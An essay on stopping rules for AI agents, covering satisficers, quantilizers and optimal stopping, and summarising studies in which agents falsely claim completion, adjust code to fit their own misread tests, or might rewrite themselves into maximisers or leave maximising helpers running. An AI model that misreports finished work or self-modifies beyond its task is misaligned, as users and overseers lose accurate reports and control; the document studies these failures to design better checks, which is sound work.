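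A threshold on probability avoids both faults. An agent that needs to be 95% sure that at least nine paperclips exist would reject the gamble and would stop once its credence reached 95%. In the numerical example, its credence starts at 0.99, so it would stop without checking. A threshold of 0.9995 would make it check twice. Bostrom replied that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95% in a way people find natural. Danaher, who reports the reply, was unsure how much weight to give such possibilities. Endless checking doesn't return under this objection, but the threshold still leaves the choice of plan open, since a plan that seizes a steelworks can pass 95% as easily as one that uses a single machine.

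The threshold also relies on the agent's own credence. If the agent is 95% sure it has finished but is wrong, it stops with the task unfinished. Requiring the credence to *stay* above the threshold can make matters worse, because the agent could meet that requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off so that no new evidence could lower its estimate, as noted in the discussion of Armstrong's essay.

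### Aiming for a value rather than a minimum

Some designs penalize the agent for overshooting its goal. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a utility that falls once the agent has received a satisfactory amount of reward. The designer can train policies for several thresholds at once and compare how safely and how well each performs. A paperclip agent with a target of ten would then have a reason not to make an eleventh. It could still gain by recounting the ten, so the design limits production more than it limits verification.

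*Aspiration-based designs 2* describes an agent that tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, rather than maximise it. In one example, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to the market and buy three or six. It averages exactly 2.5 if it walks to the market and buys three with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home. The method carries the target forward from each step to the next, and it provably meets the target if the agent's model of the world is correct and some plan can reach the target.

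However, an agent could meet a target on average by taking extreme actions. To keep the global temperature at its pre-industrial level on average, for example, it could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. The post therefore has the agent choose intermediate actions, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) adds safety and performance criteria for choosing among the policies that meet the target. It also accepts a range of values as the target. If the target were a 95% to 100% chance of success, an agent at 96% would have no reason to go higher. The basic method still doesn't make the agent stop by itself. Its proof assumes a finite model in which no state recurs, so every run ends whatever the agent does.

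### Picking at random from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the *quantilizer*, which chooses among good actions without always taking the most extreme one (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It starts from a base distribution, for example how likely a person would be to take each action. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share, such as the top 10%. This share is measured by probability under the base distribution, so a rare action makes up little of it.

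The table applies this to an agent that has just filled a cauldron. It lists the agent's options from the highest to the lowest chance that the cauldron ends up full. The percentages are invented.

| Option | Chance that a person picks it | Chance that the 10% quantilizer picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a machine to guard the water level | 0.1% | 1% |
| Pour in more water | 0.9% | 9% |
| Check twice | 9% | 90% |
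| Check once | 30% | 0% |
| Stop now | 60% | 0% |

A maximiser would build the machine, while the quantilizer builds it in one case out of a hundred, ten times as often as a person. Taylor proved that the expected harm from a 10% quantilizer is always at most ten times that from following the base distribution. If the machine does 1,000 units of harm and the other options none, the expected harm is 1 for the person, 10 for the quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximiser. This limit is useful against harms that the designer forgot to include in the utility function. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people may forget to score some failures, but they should remember the ones they often cause themselves.

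The quantilizer in the table has a serious flaw as a stopping rule. Stopping ranks last, so an agent that faces the same choice after every round never stops, and its chance of having built the machine reaches about 63% after 100 rounds. MIRI notes that Taylor herself found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Stopping enters the top 10% only when a person would stop with a probability above 90%. If that probability is 95%, the top 10% includes only part of the option "stop now", and under the formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), the agent would stop half the time. A designer could also apply the quantilizer once to whole plans, so that "check twice, then stop" is a single option.

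*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. It also cautions that narrowing the top share seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

### Can a satisficer become a maximiser?

The objection to satisficing in Armstrong's essay is that a self-improving agent may not remain a satisficer. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so putting one in charge of a goal gives an expected utility at least as high as leaving the goal to a satisficer, which sometimes settles for less. If reaching the target takes a complicated plan but the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, its easiest route is to become a maximiser and carry out the plan that way.

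Several commenters objected that a satisficer already at its target has no reason to change. The reply was that becoming a maximiser would meet the target, while staying a satisficer might not. One commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips and can reach that target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser before a game show's opening coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine, making the expected number before the toss 8.5, but a maximiser would hold out for ten, making it nine.

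The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy, she would plan to refuse the nine and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong accepted the example but concluded that such an agent would often behave like a maximiser anyway. That conclusion is strongest when only the best strategy reaches the target. With a target of 8.5, Sally could follow either strategy, depending on how her designer had told her to break ties. The objection therefore shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, and sometimes must, but not that it always will.

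A satisficer could also build a maximising helper and then stop, leaving the helper running. Soares similarly points out that a system with a limited overall goal may contain subprocesses that pursue open-ended goals, such as optimising the system's memory use. A stopping rule should therefore end every process the agent started, as well as the agent's own loop.

MIRI argues that quantilizers may escape Armstrong's objection because maximising, though an effective way to satisfice, is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. A quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is rare in the base distribution. This protection may be weak for a coding agent, because programmers routinely write programs that search for the best settings. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds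 a new agent. The designer of a self-improving agent would therefore have to protect the rule from the agent's own edits.

### Do language models fit the argument?

The argument for endless checking assumes that the agent is never certain, that acting costs it nothing, and that it explicitly maximises.

It is fair to assume that an agent will always be uncertain about paperclips and cauldrons. The assumption is less convincing for a decidable goal such as the forty timed tests, where only hardware faults and misread results leave any doubt. Computers also round numbers, so in the earlier example, a program that stores its credence in the usual 64-bit format would record exactly 1 after fifteen checks. After that, it would neither gain nor lose anything by continuing to check.

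Users pay to run real agents. That cost affects an agent's behavior only if its training or instructions make it consider the cost.

Explicit maximisation is the most doubtful assumption for present systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) openly adopts it, calling it the standard assumption about instrumental rationality in the relevant machine learning and AI safety literatures. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that neither rationality nor practical success requires agents to maximise expected utility, and it proposes building AI tools that are coherent only within a limited scope. A language model produces its next reply from patterns learned in training. In the coding agents described earlier, the model's own reply ends the loop, and the surrounding program never calculates what another check would gain. These agents also often stop too early,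 as in the telecom repair that ended at 27.5 Mbps, which an agent driven to remove every doubt would not do. They sometimes fail to notice that they have finished, but that is different from noticing and wanting to be surer.

There are still reasons to take the argument seriously. Reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks and doesn't penalise extra steps favours any habit that raises the success rate, including checking again. A model trained this way could behave much like a maximiser without calculating anything. Training would probably not push the habit very far, though, because the signal in favour of further checks soon becomes faint. Over 1,000 training runs, the first check in the example would cut the expected failures from ten to one. The third check would need about 100,000 runs to show the same difference. A model that reasons at length about its goal might go further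 than its training rewarded, and so might an optimising program that it writes and runs. Bostrom and Soares were writing about AI far more capable than the systems of their time, so early stopping in current agents doesn't refute them.

A designer can include a deadline and a penalty for using resources in the goal without deciding which reading is right. The penalty has to be in proportion to the task. In the example, any penalty above 0.009 per check would make the agent stop at 99% without checking.

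## Checking a claim that the task is done

Even with a well-worded goal, something must decide during a run whether the work has met it, and in most current systems the model does. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and examined how each one's loop determines whether to continue after a turn. In the 13 mentioned earlier, the loop reads a signal that the model produced.

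| What ends the loop | Number of frameworks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call (a request for action) | 6 | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK |
| A call to a dedicated finishing tool | 3 | smolagents, Google ADK |
| A fixed phrase in the model's text | 2 | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A signal from the model, of an undocumented kind | 2 | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| A condition or counter in the surrounding program | 3 | LlamaIndex, Dify |
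| Not documented | 1 | CrewAI |

Some frameworks support several rules, and the table counts each framework under its usual one. Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks to cover different designs rather than at random, so the counts don't show how common each rule is among deployed agents.

The most common rule ends a run when the model's reply doesn't request an action, so a model that pauses to comment on its progress ends the run by accident. OpenHands, a coding agent whose source code Wang and colleagues read separately, then records the run as "finished". Its code defines that status as having completed the task and has another status for stuck agents. Anyone who counts successes from these records will include some runs that ended only because the model didn't request an action.

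An explicit signal avoids this accident, but the model can omit it. Wang and colleagues compared two rules on twelve synthetic scenarios with eight models. The first rule treated a reply without a tool call as the end of the model's turn, and 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted. The second rule required the model to add a tag naming the stage of the task. A missing tag ended 22.7% of those runs, and a premature claim of completion ended 1.6%. The task completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower with tags. Only that version included instructions about tags, so the stopping rule may not be the only cause of the difference.

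A designer can also have something other than the working model decide when the task is done. The surrounding program can end the run when an outside test passes, if one exists for the task. Or a second model, often called a critic, can read the record of the run and judge whether the work is done. Both methods take extra resources, so their value depends on how often the agent's own claims are wrong.

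### How often agents claim completion falsely

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine recent models on 69 software projects with 574 steps in total. Each step is a complete request, such as upgrading an interpreter for the programming language Lua from version 5.3 to 5.4. The agent has two to four hours per step, starts from the code it left after the previous step, and decides for itself when to stop. The step passes only if the code passes every test, most of which are hidden.

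To find out how failed steps end, Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 passed and failed steps. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the agents' final reports into four groups without knowing which model had written a report or whether the step had passed. When it labelled 209 of the steps a second time, the two labels agreed in 94.5% of comparisons.

| Final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Declares the step complete and names no gap | 52% |
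| Names a failing check or a missing feature | 26% |
| Gives the time budget as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

The first row contains the false completions. In the second row, the agent also stopped with the work unfinished, but its report named a gap, which gave the user reason to look again. These agents had a median of 66 minutes left, so a program could detect the gap and restart the loop. It's unclear how often that would lead to a pass. Zeng and colleagues note that they can't tell from their runs whether more time would help, because failing agents seldom used the time they had.

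A clean report, in which an agent says a step is done and mentions no gaps, is weak evidence of success because agents write such reports for both passed and failed steps. Out of 100 steps, about 65 fail, and 34 of those have clean reports. The other 35 pass, and 26 of those have clean reports. About 34 of the 60 clean reports are therefore false, so a clean report lowers the estimated chance of failure only from 65% to 57%.

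Clean reports are much more informative from some models than from others. When Claude Opus 5.5 gave a clean report, the step failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% across all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%, so its clean reports were almost no evidence that a step had succeeded.

The strictness of the tests may explain some of these false claims. In 113 of the 574 steps, the agent has to make existing code faster, and the step passes only if the new code runs faster than a reference solution. In 88.2% of the failed attempts at these steps, the output was correct but the code was too slow. An agent that doesn't know the required speed can't tell that it should continue.

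Robot tasks test this differently because cameras show the outcome. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had two agents control simulated robot arms on 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. Reaching the goal didn't end a run, so the agent had to declare completion itself. A separate program scored the recorded motion. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed runs by claiming the task was complete, and Codex ended 70.9% of its failed runs that way.

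Most completion claims were still true, because both agents succeeded in most runs. Of the claims each agent made, 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's were false. A user can judge how far to trust a claim from these lower figures. The higher figures measure how many failures a designer would miss by relying on the claim alone.

The agents often already had enough evidence to tell that they had failed. On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge only the last camera images the agent had already received. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model, without the history of the run. The agents had made most of their false claims without a new observation (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). An obvious precaution is to reject any completion claim that doesn't follow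 a new observation, although Bai and colleagues didn't test this rule.

Checking individual actions helped much less. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether each grasp and placement worked. When the program reported failed actions to the agent, the share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0%, but the success rate didn't improve. A robot can put each of three dominoes down safely and still leave them too far apart to knock one another over.

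Agents can also wrongly report that a task is impossible. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied eight blind people who used an agent to operate desktop programs for three weeks. The participants issued 1,258 commands to an agent running GPT-5, and the researchers later ran the same commands with four other models. In 2,148 of the 6,290 attempts, the agent completed at least one required step but not the task. In such attempts, GPT-5 completed an average of 68.3% of the required steps before failing.

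Kodandaram and colleagues list stopping behaviour among the recurring problems, along with failures to find controls and to plan several steps ahead. In one case, the agent wrongly reported that Microsoft Word had no matching option for custom margins. The agent didn't claim success, so this isn't a false completion, and a check that examines only claims of success would miss it. A user who can't see the screen is also less likely to notice the mistake.

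### How often agents miss completion

The stage tags that Wang and colleagues required in simulated telecom support also show the opposite error. The researchers found the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment, so the scoring did not rely on the model's own account.

GPT-4.1 was right in 88.9% of checks after completion but in only 5.8% of checks partway through. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 87.3% and 11.5%. Across the five models that did worst partway through, 82% to 90% of the wrong but readable tags were for a stage before any action, and the other 10% to 18% were for completion.

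GPT-6 Astra showed the reverse pattern described earlier, becoming unreliable only after completion. Its missed completions were concentrated in 18 checks after it had handed the customer to a human and 42 checks where the fault was gone but the customer hadn't yet confirmed it. It reported completion in none of these checks. The model may have been waiting for confirmation, which would be reasonable at a help desk. Wang and colleagues don't claim this was the cause, and they detected confirmations only by keyword search.

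If the scoring had not allowed for stray formatting, none of GPT-6 Astra's tags would have counted as correct at any stage. The figures describe a model together with the service that runs it, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a newer generation. Accuracy also varied with the setting. Claude Opus 5 was right in 63.6% of checks after completion in the telecom test, but in 98.8% in a second test with scripted conversations.

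Who is assigned the remaining work also affects the reports. When Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the model still needed in the scripted conversations and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. A model could take "completed" to mean that its own share was done, so a designer who divides a task among several agents should ask separately about each share and about the whole.

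### A certificate that a program can check

*When May an Agent Stop?* proposes *evidence-carrying termination*, a check that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its work. The agent has to submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to recorded evidence, and a fixed program then accepts or rejects the certificate.

Suppose an agent has to find out how much a shop's sales in its northern region rose from March to April. The check has four parts:

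1. The *contract* states what a finished answer needs. Someone other than the agent fixes it before the run. Here, the answer has one required entry, the increase. It must rest on two records, one for each month and both for the northern region, and subtraction is the only permitted calculation.
2. The *ledger* is a list of receipts for the agent's tool calls. Each receipt records the call, whether it succeeded, the value it returned, and the region and date that the value covers. Suppose the receipts give sales of 120 for March and 150 for April.
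3. The *certificate* is the agent's claim in a fixed format. It gives the increase as 30, cites the two receipts and names subtraction as the calculation. It also includes digests, which are short codes computed from the task description and the ledger, so that a certificate for another task or an altered ledger doesn't match.
4. The *replay* tests the claim. The program confirms that the digests match, that no required entry is missing, and that both receipts exist, record successful calls and cover the right region and months. It then subtracts 120 from 150 itself, gets 30, and returns "complete".

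If the agent had cited the southern region's sales for March, the receipt would have failed the region check. If it had claimed an increase of 35, the replay would have failed. In both cases, the program returns "continue" with a code for the reason, so the agent knows what to repair. The program also returns "continue" if it hits an error itself, so such an error leads to a missed completion rather than a false one.

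The check always ends because the contract permits only a fixed list of simple calculations, such as sums, differences and rankings. The agent cannot submit its own program as proof, so the check never requires deciding what an arbitrary program does, which no method can do in every case.

The main experiment used synthetic tasks of this kind. Each run began either with all the evidence in place or with something missing that the agent could still obtain. The main analysis covers 22 tasks, with three runs from each starting point, for a total of 66 finished and 66 unfinished starts per method. The baselines included a critic from an existing agent program, along with that program's single attempt at recovery, and a language model that read the full record of the run.

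| Method | Stopped too early, out of 66 unfinished starts | Wrongly continued, out of 66 finished starts | Completed with support, out of all 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic with recovery | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Model critic with the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Giving a model the full record cut false completions from 40 to 18 but introduced 21 missed completions. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, so a newer model might do better.

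Rejecting a claim that the task is done doesn't supply the missing work. Even with certificates, 35 of the 132 runs ended without a supported completion. In 18 of the 66 unfinished runs, the agent successfully went back for more evidence, and 17 of those runs then completed.

The zeros in the table need some caution, because many of the planted faults broke conditions that the check was built to enforce. On three further kinds of fault, which were new in this experiment, the certificate method stopped too early in 0 of 18 runs and the existing critic in 6 of 18. In an earlier test on saved snapshots, removing the replay let through all 36 answers with an altered value, and removing the test of scope let through 12 of 36 answers about the wrong entity or date.

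On average, the certificate method used 0.90 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and 2.34 more seconds per run than the existing critic. The extra charge was about a quarter of a US cent. For many real tasks, writing the contract will probably be a larger burden, because someone has to list every required entry and permitted calculation before the agent starts.

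An accepted certificate shows only that the answer follows from the recorded evidence under the contract. If the shop's database contains the wrong sales for March, the check will accept a wrong increase. It will also accept an incomplete answer if the contract omits something the user wanted. The check relies on the program that writes the receipts to record the results correctly. The digests reveal later changes to a record, but they don't show that the original record was true. The method is hard to apply to a request such as "make this letter more polite", because simple calculations can't settle whether the letter is more polite.

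### Why an agent's own tests confirm its misreading

For a coding task, the contract is often a set of tests, and agents frequently write these themselves. Such tests can catch coding slips but not misreadings of the specification. Suppose a specification uses day-first dates, and the agent reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. It writes a program that returns 4 March and a test that expects 4 March, so the test passes. The test would catch a program that returned 4 May by mistake. But it can't catch the misreading, and neither can more tests like it, because the agent uses the same misreading to choose the expected answers.

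Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen 3.8 Max made its code worse to match a test it had written itself. The model was building a mail server, and its workspace contained the official standard for the command that moves messages. The model reversed the order of the command's arguments, which violated the standard.

Tests supplied by others can leave gaps too. Claude Fable 5.1 built a web page layout program that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden tests. An agent can also dismiss evidence that contradicts its interpretation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required 0. It accepted the result because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

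An *independent reference* helps because its expected answers don't come from the agent's reading of the task. Zeng and colleagues found that passing and failing runs of the same step differed mainly in what they checked against. In a step on encrypted connections, a passing run of Claude Opus 5.5 found an established test suite for the protocol, ran it, and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing run of Gemini 4 Argon tested only against OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. OpenSSL is also independent of the agent, but connecting to it successfully tests only the behaviour those connections use.

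When a program's behaviour is supposed to stay the same, an earlier version can serve as a reference. In one migration, two agents upgraded the same component without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One agent compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade, while the other didn't and failed.

An agent can sometimes check a program by comparing two of its outputs. One agent working on a tool that reads debugging information compiled the same programs with that information in an older and a newer format, then compared what the tool reported for each. This comparison exposes an error that a failing run left uncorrected. The method needs no outside reference answer, but it misses any mistake that affects both formats equally.

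These are individual runs, so they don't show how often a better reference would turn a failure into a pass. They do suggest checking where each test's expected answer came from. If it came from the agent's own reading of the request, the test can show that the code does what the agent intended, but somebody still has to check that this is what the request meant.

### Asking another model to review the work

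If no test exists, a designer might ask a second model to judge the finished work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how well this works for code. They collected wrong implementations from ten models and paired each with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same request. The same ten models then each reviewed 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them.

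The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. If used to check whether a task is done, the lenient reviewers would accept most false claims of completion, and the strict ones would often reject work that was complete.

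Lenient and strict reviewers can be compared by the share of wrong work they reject minus the share of correct work they reject. A reviewer that rejects everything or accepts everything scores 0, and a perfect reviewer scores 1. None of the ten reviewers scored above 0.15.

The fresh judge in the robot study caught 70.2% and 80.9% of the false claims, which seems much better, but a judge that rejected every run would have caught all of them. The evidence also differs, because a photograph can show that a part isn't in its slot, while source code often doesn't show how a program will behave on an unusual input. A second model is therefore more promising where the failure is visible in the material it receives. Before relying on one, a designer should measure how often it accepts unfinished work and how often it rejects finished work.

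### The value of one outside message

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much agents gain from a correct verdict. They built 280 chains of 20 coding requests each from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting with the code as it stood after the previous request, and it never learns whether its earlier work passed. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test for all 20 requests.

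The ten models completed 51% of the chains on average. In a second version, after each failed request, the agent received a message that verification had failed, without details, and had one chance to repair the work. Completion rose to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models, and for three of them it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A new attempt on the same code without the message didn't help, so the gain came from the message rather than the extra attempt.

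The message matters because later work builds on earlier mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 96.5% of requests when no earlier failure remained in the code, but 78.1% when three or more did. Part of this gap arises because failures cluster around difficult requests. To control for difficulty, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code, where the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower than on code with an undetected mistake. After an agent repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than on code that had passed from the start.

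Whether anyone had checked the code mattered much more than who wrote it. When all earlier work had passed its tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on code written by people, with an average difference of about one percentage point. The best time to check is therefore before the next request, while a mistake affects only one piece of work.

The repairs had costs. Each chain needed 47 to 294 more calls to the model. The share of chains in which the agent broke a test that had previously passed also rose by 3 to 9 points, because the agent had to repair its code without knowing what was wrong. A check that names the failing tests does better than one that only reports failure. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the tests once achieved about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. (Repeated attempts can also let wrong work slip through if the check itself makes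 mistakes.)

Cuadron and Gupta measured the harm from false alarms by rejecting some correct work at random. In about 98% of these cases, the code still passed after the agent's unnecessary repair. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the gain from checking. They ran this test with only two models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. For similar work, occasionally rejecting a correct submission uses some extra calls, while accepting an incorrect one leaves a mistake in the code that every later request builds on. A designer choosing between two imperfect checks should therefore usually prefer the one that wrongly accepts less, even if it wrongly rejects a little more.

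## Deciding when more searching is not worth its cost

An agent searching for the best answer usually has no way to check that the search is complete, but it can estimate how much the next attempt is likely to gain and compare that with the resources it would use.

### Pandora's box

The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general form of this problem in the late 1970s. In his version, Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value. She knows how likely each possible value is, but must pay a fee to open a box. She can stop at any time and take the best prize found so far. She wants to maximise the average value of that prize minus the fees.

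An agent that makes repeated attempts at one problem has, in effect, an endless supply of identical boxes. Suppose each attempt costs 0.02 and gets a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the best score so far is m, the next attempt beats it with probability 1 − m, and the average improvement when it does is (1 − m)/2. The expected gain is therefore (1 − m)²/2.

| Best score so far | Expected gain from one more attempt | Gain minus cost |
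|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | −0.015 |

The threshold τ is the score at which the expected gain from another attempt equals its cost. For any distribution of scores v and any cost c, it solves E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c, where E is the average. Weitzman's rule is to keep making attempts until the best score reaches τ, which is 0.8 here. Looking one attempt ahead is enough because the best score never falls, so once the next attempt isn't worth its cost, no later attempt will be either.

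Each attempt has a one in five chance of scoring above 0.8, so the agent needs five attempts on average, for a total deduction of 0.10. The score it accepts lies between 0.8 and 1 and averages 0.9, which leaves a net value of 0.8. The net value always equals τ under this rule, because the average excess over τ equals the average deduction for the attempts. An agent that fixes the number of attempts in advance does worse, because it makes all of them even if the first one scores 0.95. Its best choice is six attempts, which gives a net value of about 0.74.

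If the boxes differ, each has its own τ. Pandora opens them in order from the highest τ down and stops when her best prize is at least as good as every remaining τ. Suppose one model always gives an answer worth 0.6, while another gives an answer worth 1 with probability 0.2 and worth 0 otherwise. Each costs 0.05 to run once. The thresholds are 0.55 for the reliable model and 0.75 for the risky one, so the agent should try the risky one first, even though its answers are worth only 0.2 on average. That order yields an average of 0.59 after costs, compared with 0.58 for the reverse order, because the agent doesn't need to run the second model if the risky one succeeds.

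### When the agent doesn't know the odds

The threshold depends heavily on how often very good answers occur. Suppose scores still average 0.5 but follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. With the same cost of 0.02, τ rises from 0.8 to about 1.6, and the agent needs 25 attempts on average instead of five. An agent that assumes the wrong distribution can stop far too early or far too late.

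*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies Weitzman's rule to language models without assuming that the distribution of answer scores is known. The usual method, best-of-N, generates a fixed number of answers, scores them with a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and returns the highest-scoring one. The paper's algorithm instead estimates τ, the rule's stopping threshold, from the scores seen so far, adds a margin for uncertainty, and stops when the best score exceeds the total. The margin is wide when there are few samples, so the algorithm keeps generating answers, and it narrows as more scores come in.

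The guarantee limits how far the algorithm falls short of Weitzman's rule applied by someone who knows the distribution. No method can keep this shortfall small for every possible distribution, because the agent might always have missed a rare, enormous score. Kalayci and colleagues therefore assume that the distribution belongs to a known family. For exponentially distributed scores, whenever the upper estimate holds, the expected shortfall is at most about the average score of one attempt, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is fairly loose, so the experiments are a better guide to the likely saving.

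A score that is excellent for one prompt can be mediocre for another, so the algorithm first estimates the score that only the top 1% of answers to the prompt would reach. It then converts each answer's score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the answer. This chance is 100% for scores at or above the top-1% benchmark and 54% for a score one point below it.

Kalayci and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. Adaptive stopping needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than best-of-N to reach the same average quality, and the reduction was larger at stricter quality targets. They measured quality by the reward model's rating, so the results don't show how often the answers were right.

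Even a good stopping rule may gain nothing if the score it uses is unreliable. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) used the same rule to decide how many candidates to sample for each step of a mathematical solution, with a reward model rating the steps. The best version reached 71.4% accuracy over 23 sets of problems, compared with 72.7% for generating eight complete solutions and picking the one with the best final rating. At least one of the eight solutions was right in 79.8% of cases, so the reward model sometimes failed to pick out a right answer that the language model had produced.

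### Another check or an answer

An agent often has one candidate answer and must decide whether to check it again or commit to it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies this decision with a variant of Pandora's box. Exactly one of three boxes contains a prize of 1. The agent can open a box to check it, which multiplies the final reward by a discount γ, or commit to a box and end the game.

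Their rule is to commit if the agent's probability for some box exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the agent should commit at once, because committing is worth 0.6 and any strategy that starts with a check is worth at most 0.5. With γ = 0.8, checking the most likely box and then following the rule is worth about 0.74, which is more than the 0.6 from committing.

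The first half of the rule is always right, but the second half can fail when several boxes are almost equally likely. With probabilities of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31 and γ = 0.4, an agent following the rule would check. But committing is worth 0.38 and checking first is worth only 0.276, because a failed check still leaves the agent guessing between two boxes. A designer should compare the values of the two choices, not just the agent's confidence and the discount.

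Ding and colleagues gave 100 such games to Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Its moves matched the reference strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities and in 94% when the prompt included them. The average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625. The 94% shows that a small model can make this trade-off when it is given the probabilities. The 23% is less informative, because the reference strategy depends on probabilities the model didn't have.

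Real tasks don't come with these probabilities, so the method, Calibrate-Then-Act, estimates them first and puts them in the prompt. In one test, the agent could answer a factual question from memory or look it up for a smaller reward. Looking it up was worthwhile if the chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by γ, was at least the chance of being right from memory. The model's stated confidence was a poor estimate of its chance of being right from memory, differing from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to earlier questions cut this difference to about 3 points.

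The gains on these tasks were much smaller than in the game of boxes. On factual questions, the average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. In another task, the agent had to load a data file whose format it could guess from the name, test for, or discover by running code. An agent trained with reinforcement learning alone always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, however much tests cost relative to attempts. An agent trained with the estimated probabilities in the prompt adapted to the costs, but the reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268, so always testing first was nearly as good in that setting.

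### Repeated tries against an imperfect check

A common rule is for an agent to keep trying until an answer passes a check. If the check never accepts a wrong answer, more tries can only help. But most checks, such as test suites and model judges, sometimes accept wrong answers, which limits how reliable the accepted answers can be, no matter how many times the agent tries.

Suppose a check passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and one try in five produces a right answer. Out of 100 tries, 19 of the 20 right answers pass, and so do 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 83% of the time (19 out of 23). If only one try in fifty is right, then out of 1,000 tries, 19 of the 20 right answers and 49 of the 980 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right only 28% of the time.

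The next table follows an agent with a one in fifty success rate that stops at the first accepted answer.

| Tries allowed | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 14.1% | 36.4% | 49.4% |
| 50 | 27.1% | 69.9% | 3.0% |
| No limit | 27.9% | 72.1% | 0% |

Allowing more tries mostly turns runs that would have ended without an answer into false completions. As in Cuadron and Gupta's coding chains, wrong acceptances usually do more damage than wrong rejections. If the check passed every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise only from 28% to 29%, but it would rise to 66% if the check passed 1% of wrong answers instead of 5%.

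Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this limit in language models. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests of two coding benchmarks, then used much larger test suites to judge whether those solutions were correct. Accepted solutions from weaker models were more often wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first try and a weak model's accepted answers are right 83% of the time, the weak model can't catch up by making more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match GPT-4o's first-try accuracy, however many attempts they made.

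They also found that if accepting a wrong answer does harm, the best number of tries can be small even when tries use no resources. When the harm was four times the benefit of a right answer, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that comparison. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. The agent soon solves the easy ones, so a long run of rejections suggests that the task is hard and that the next accepted answer will probably be wrong.

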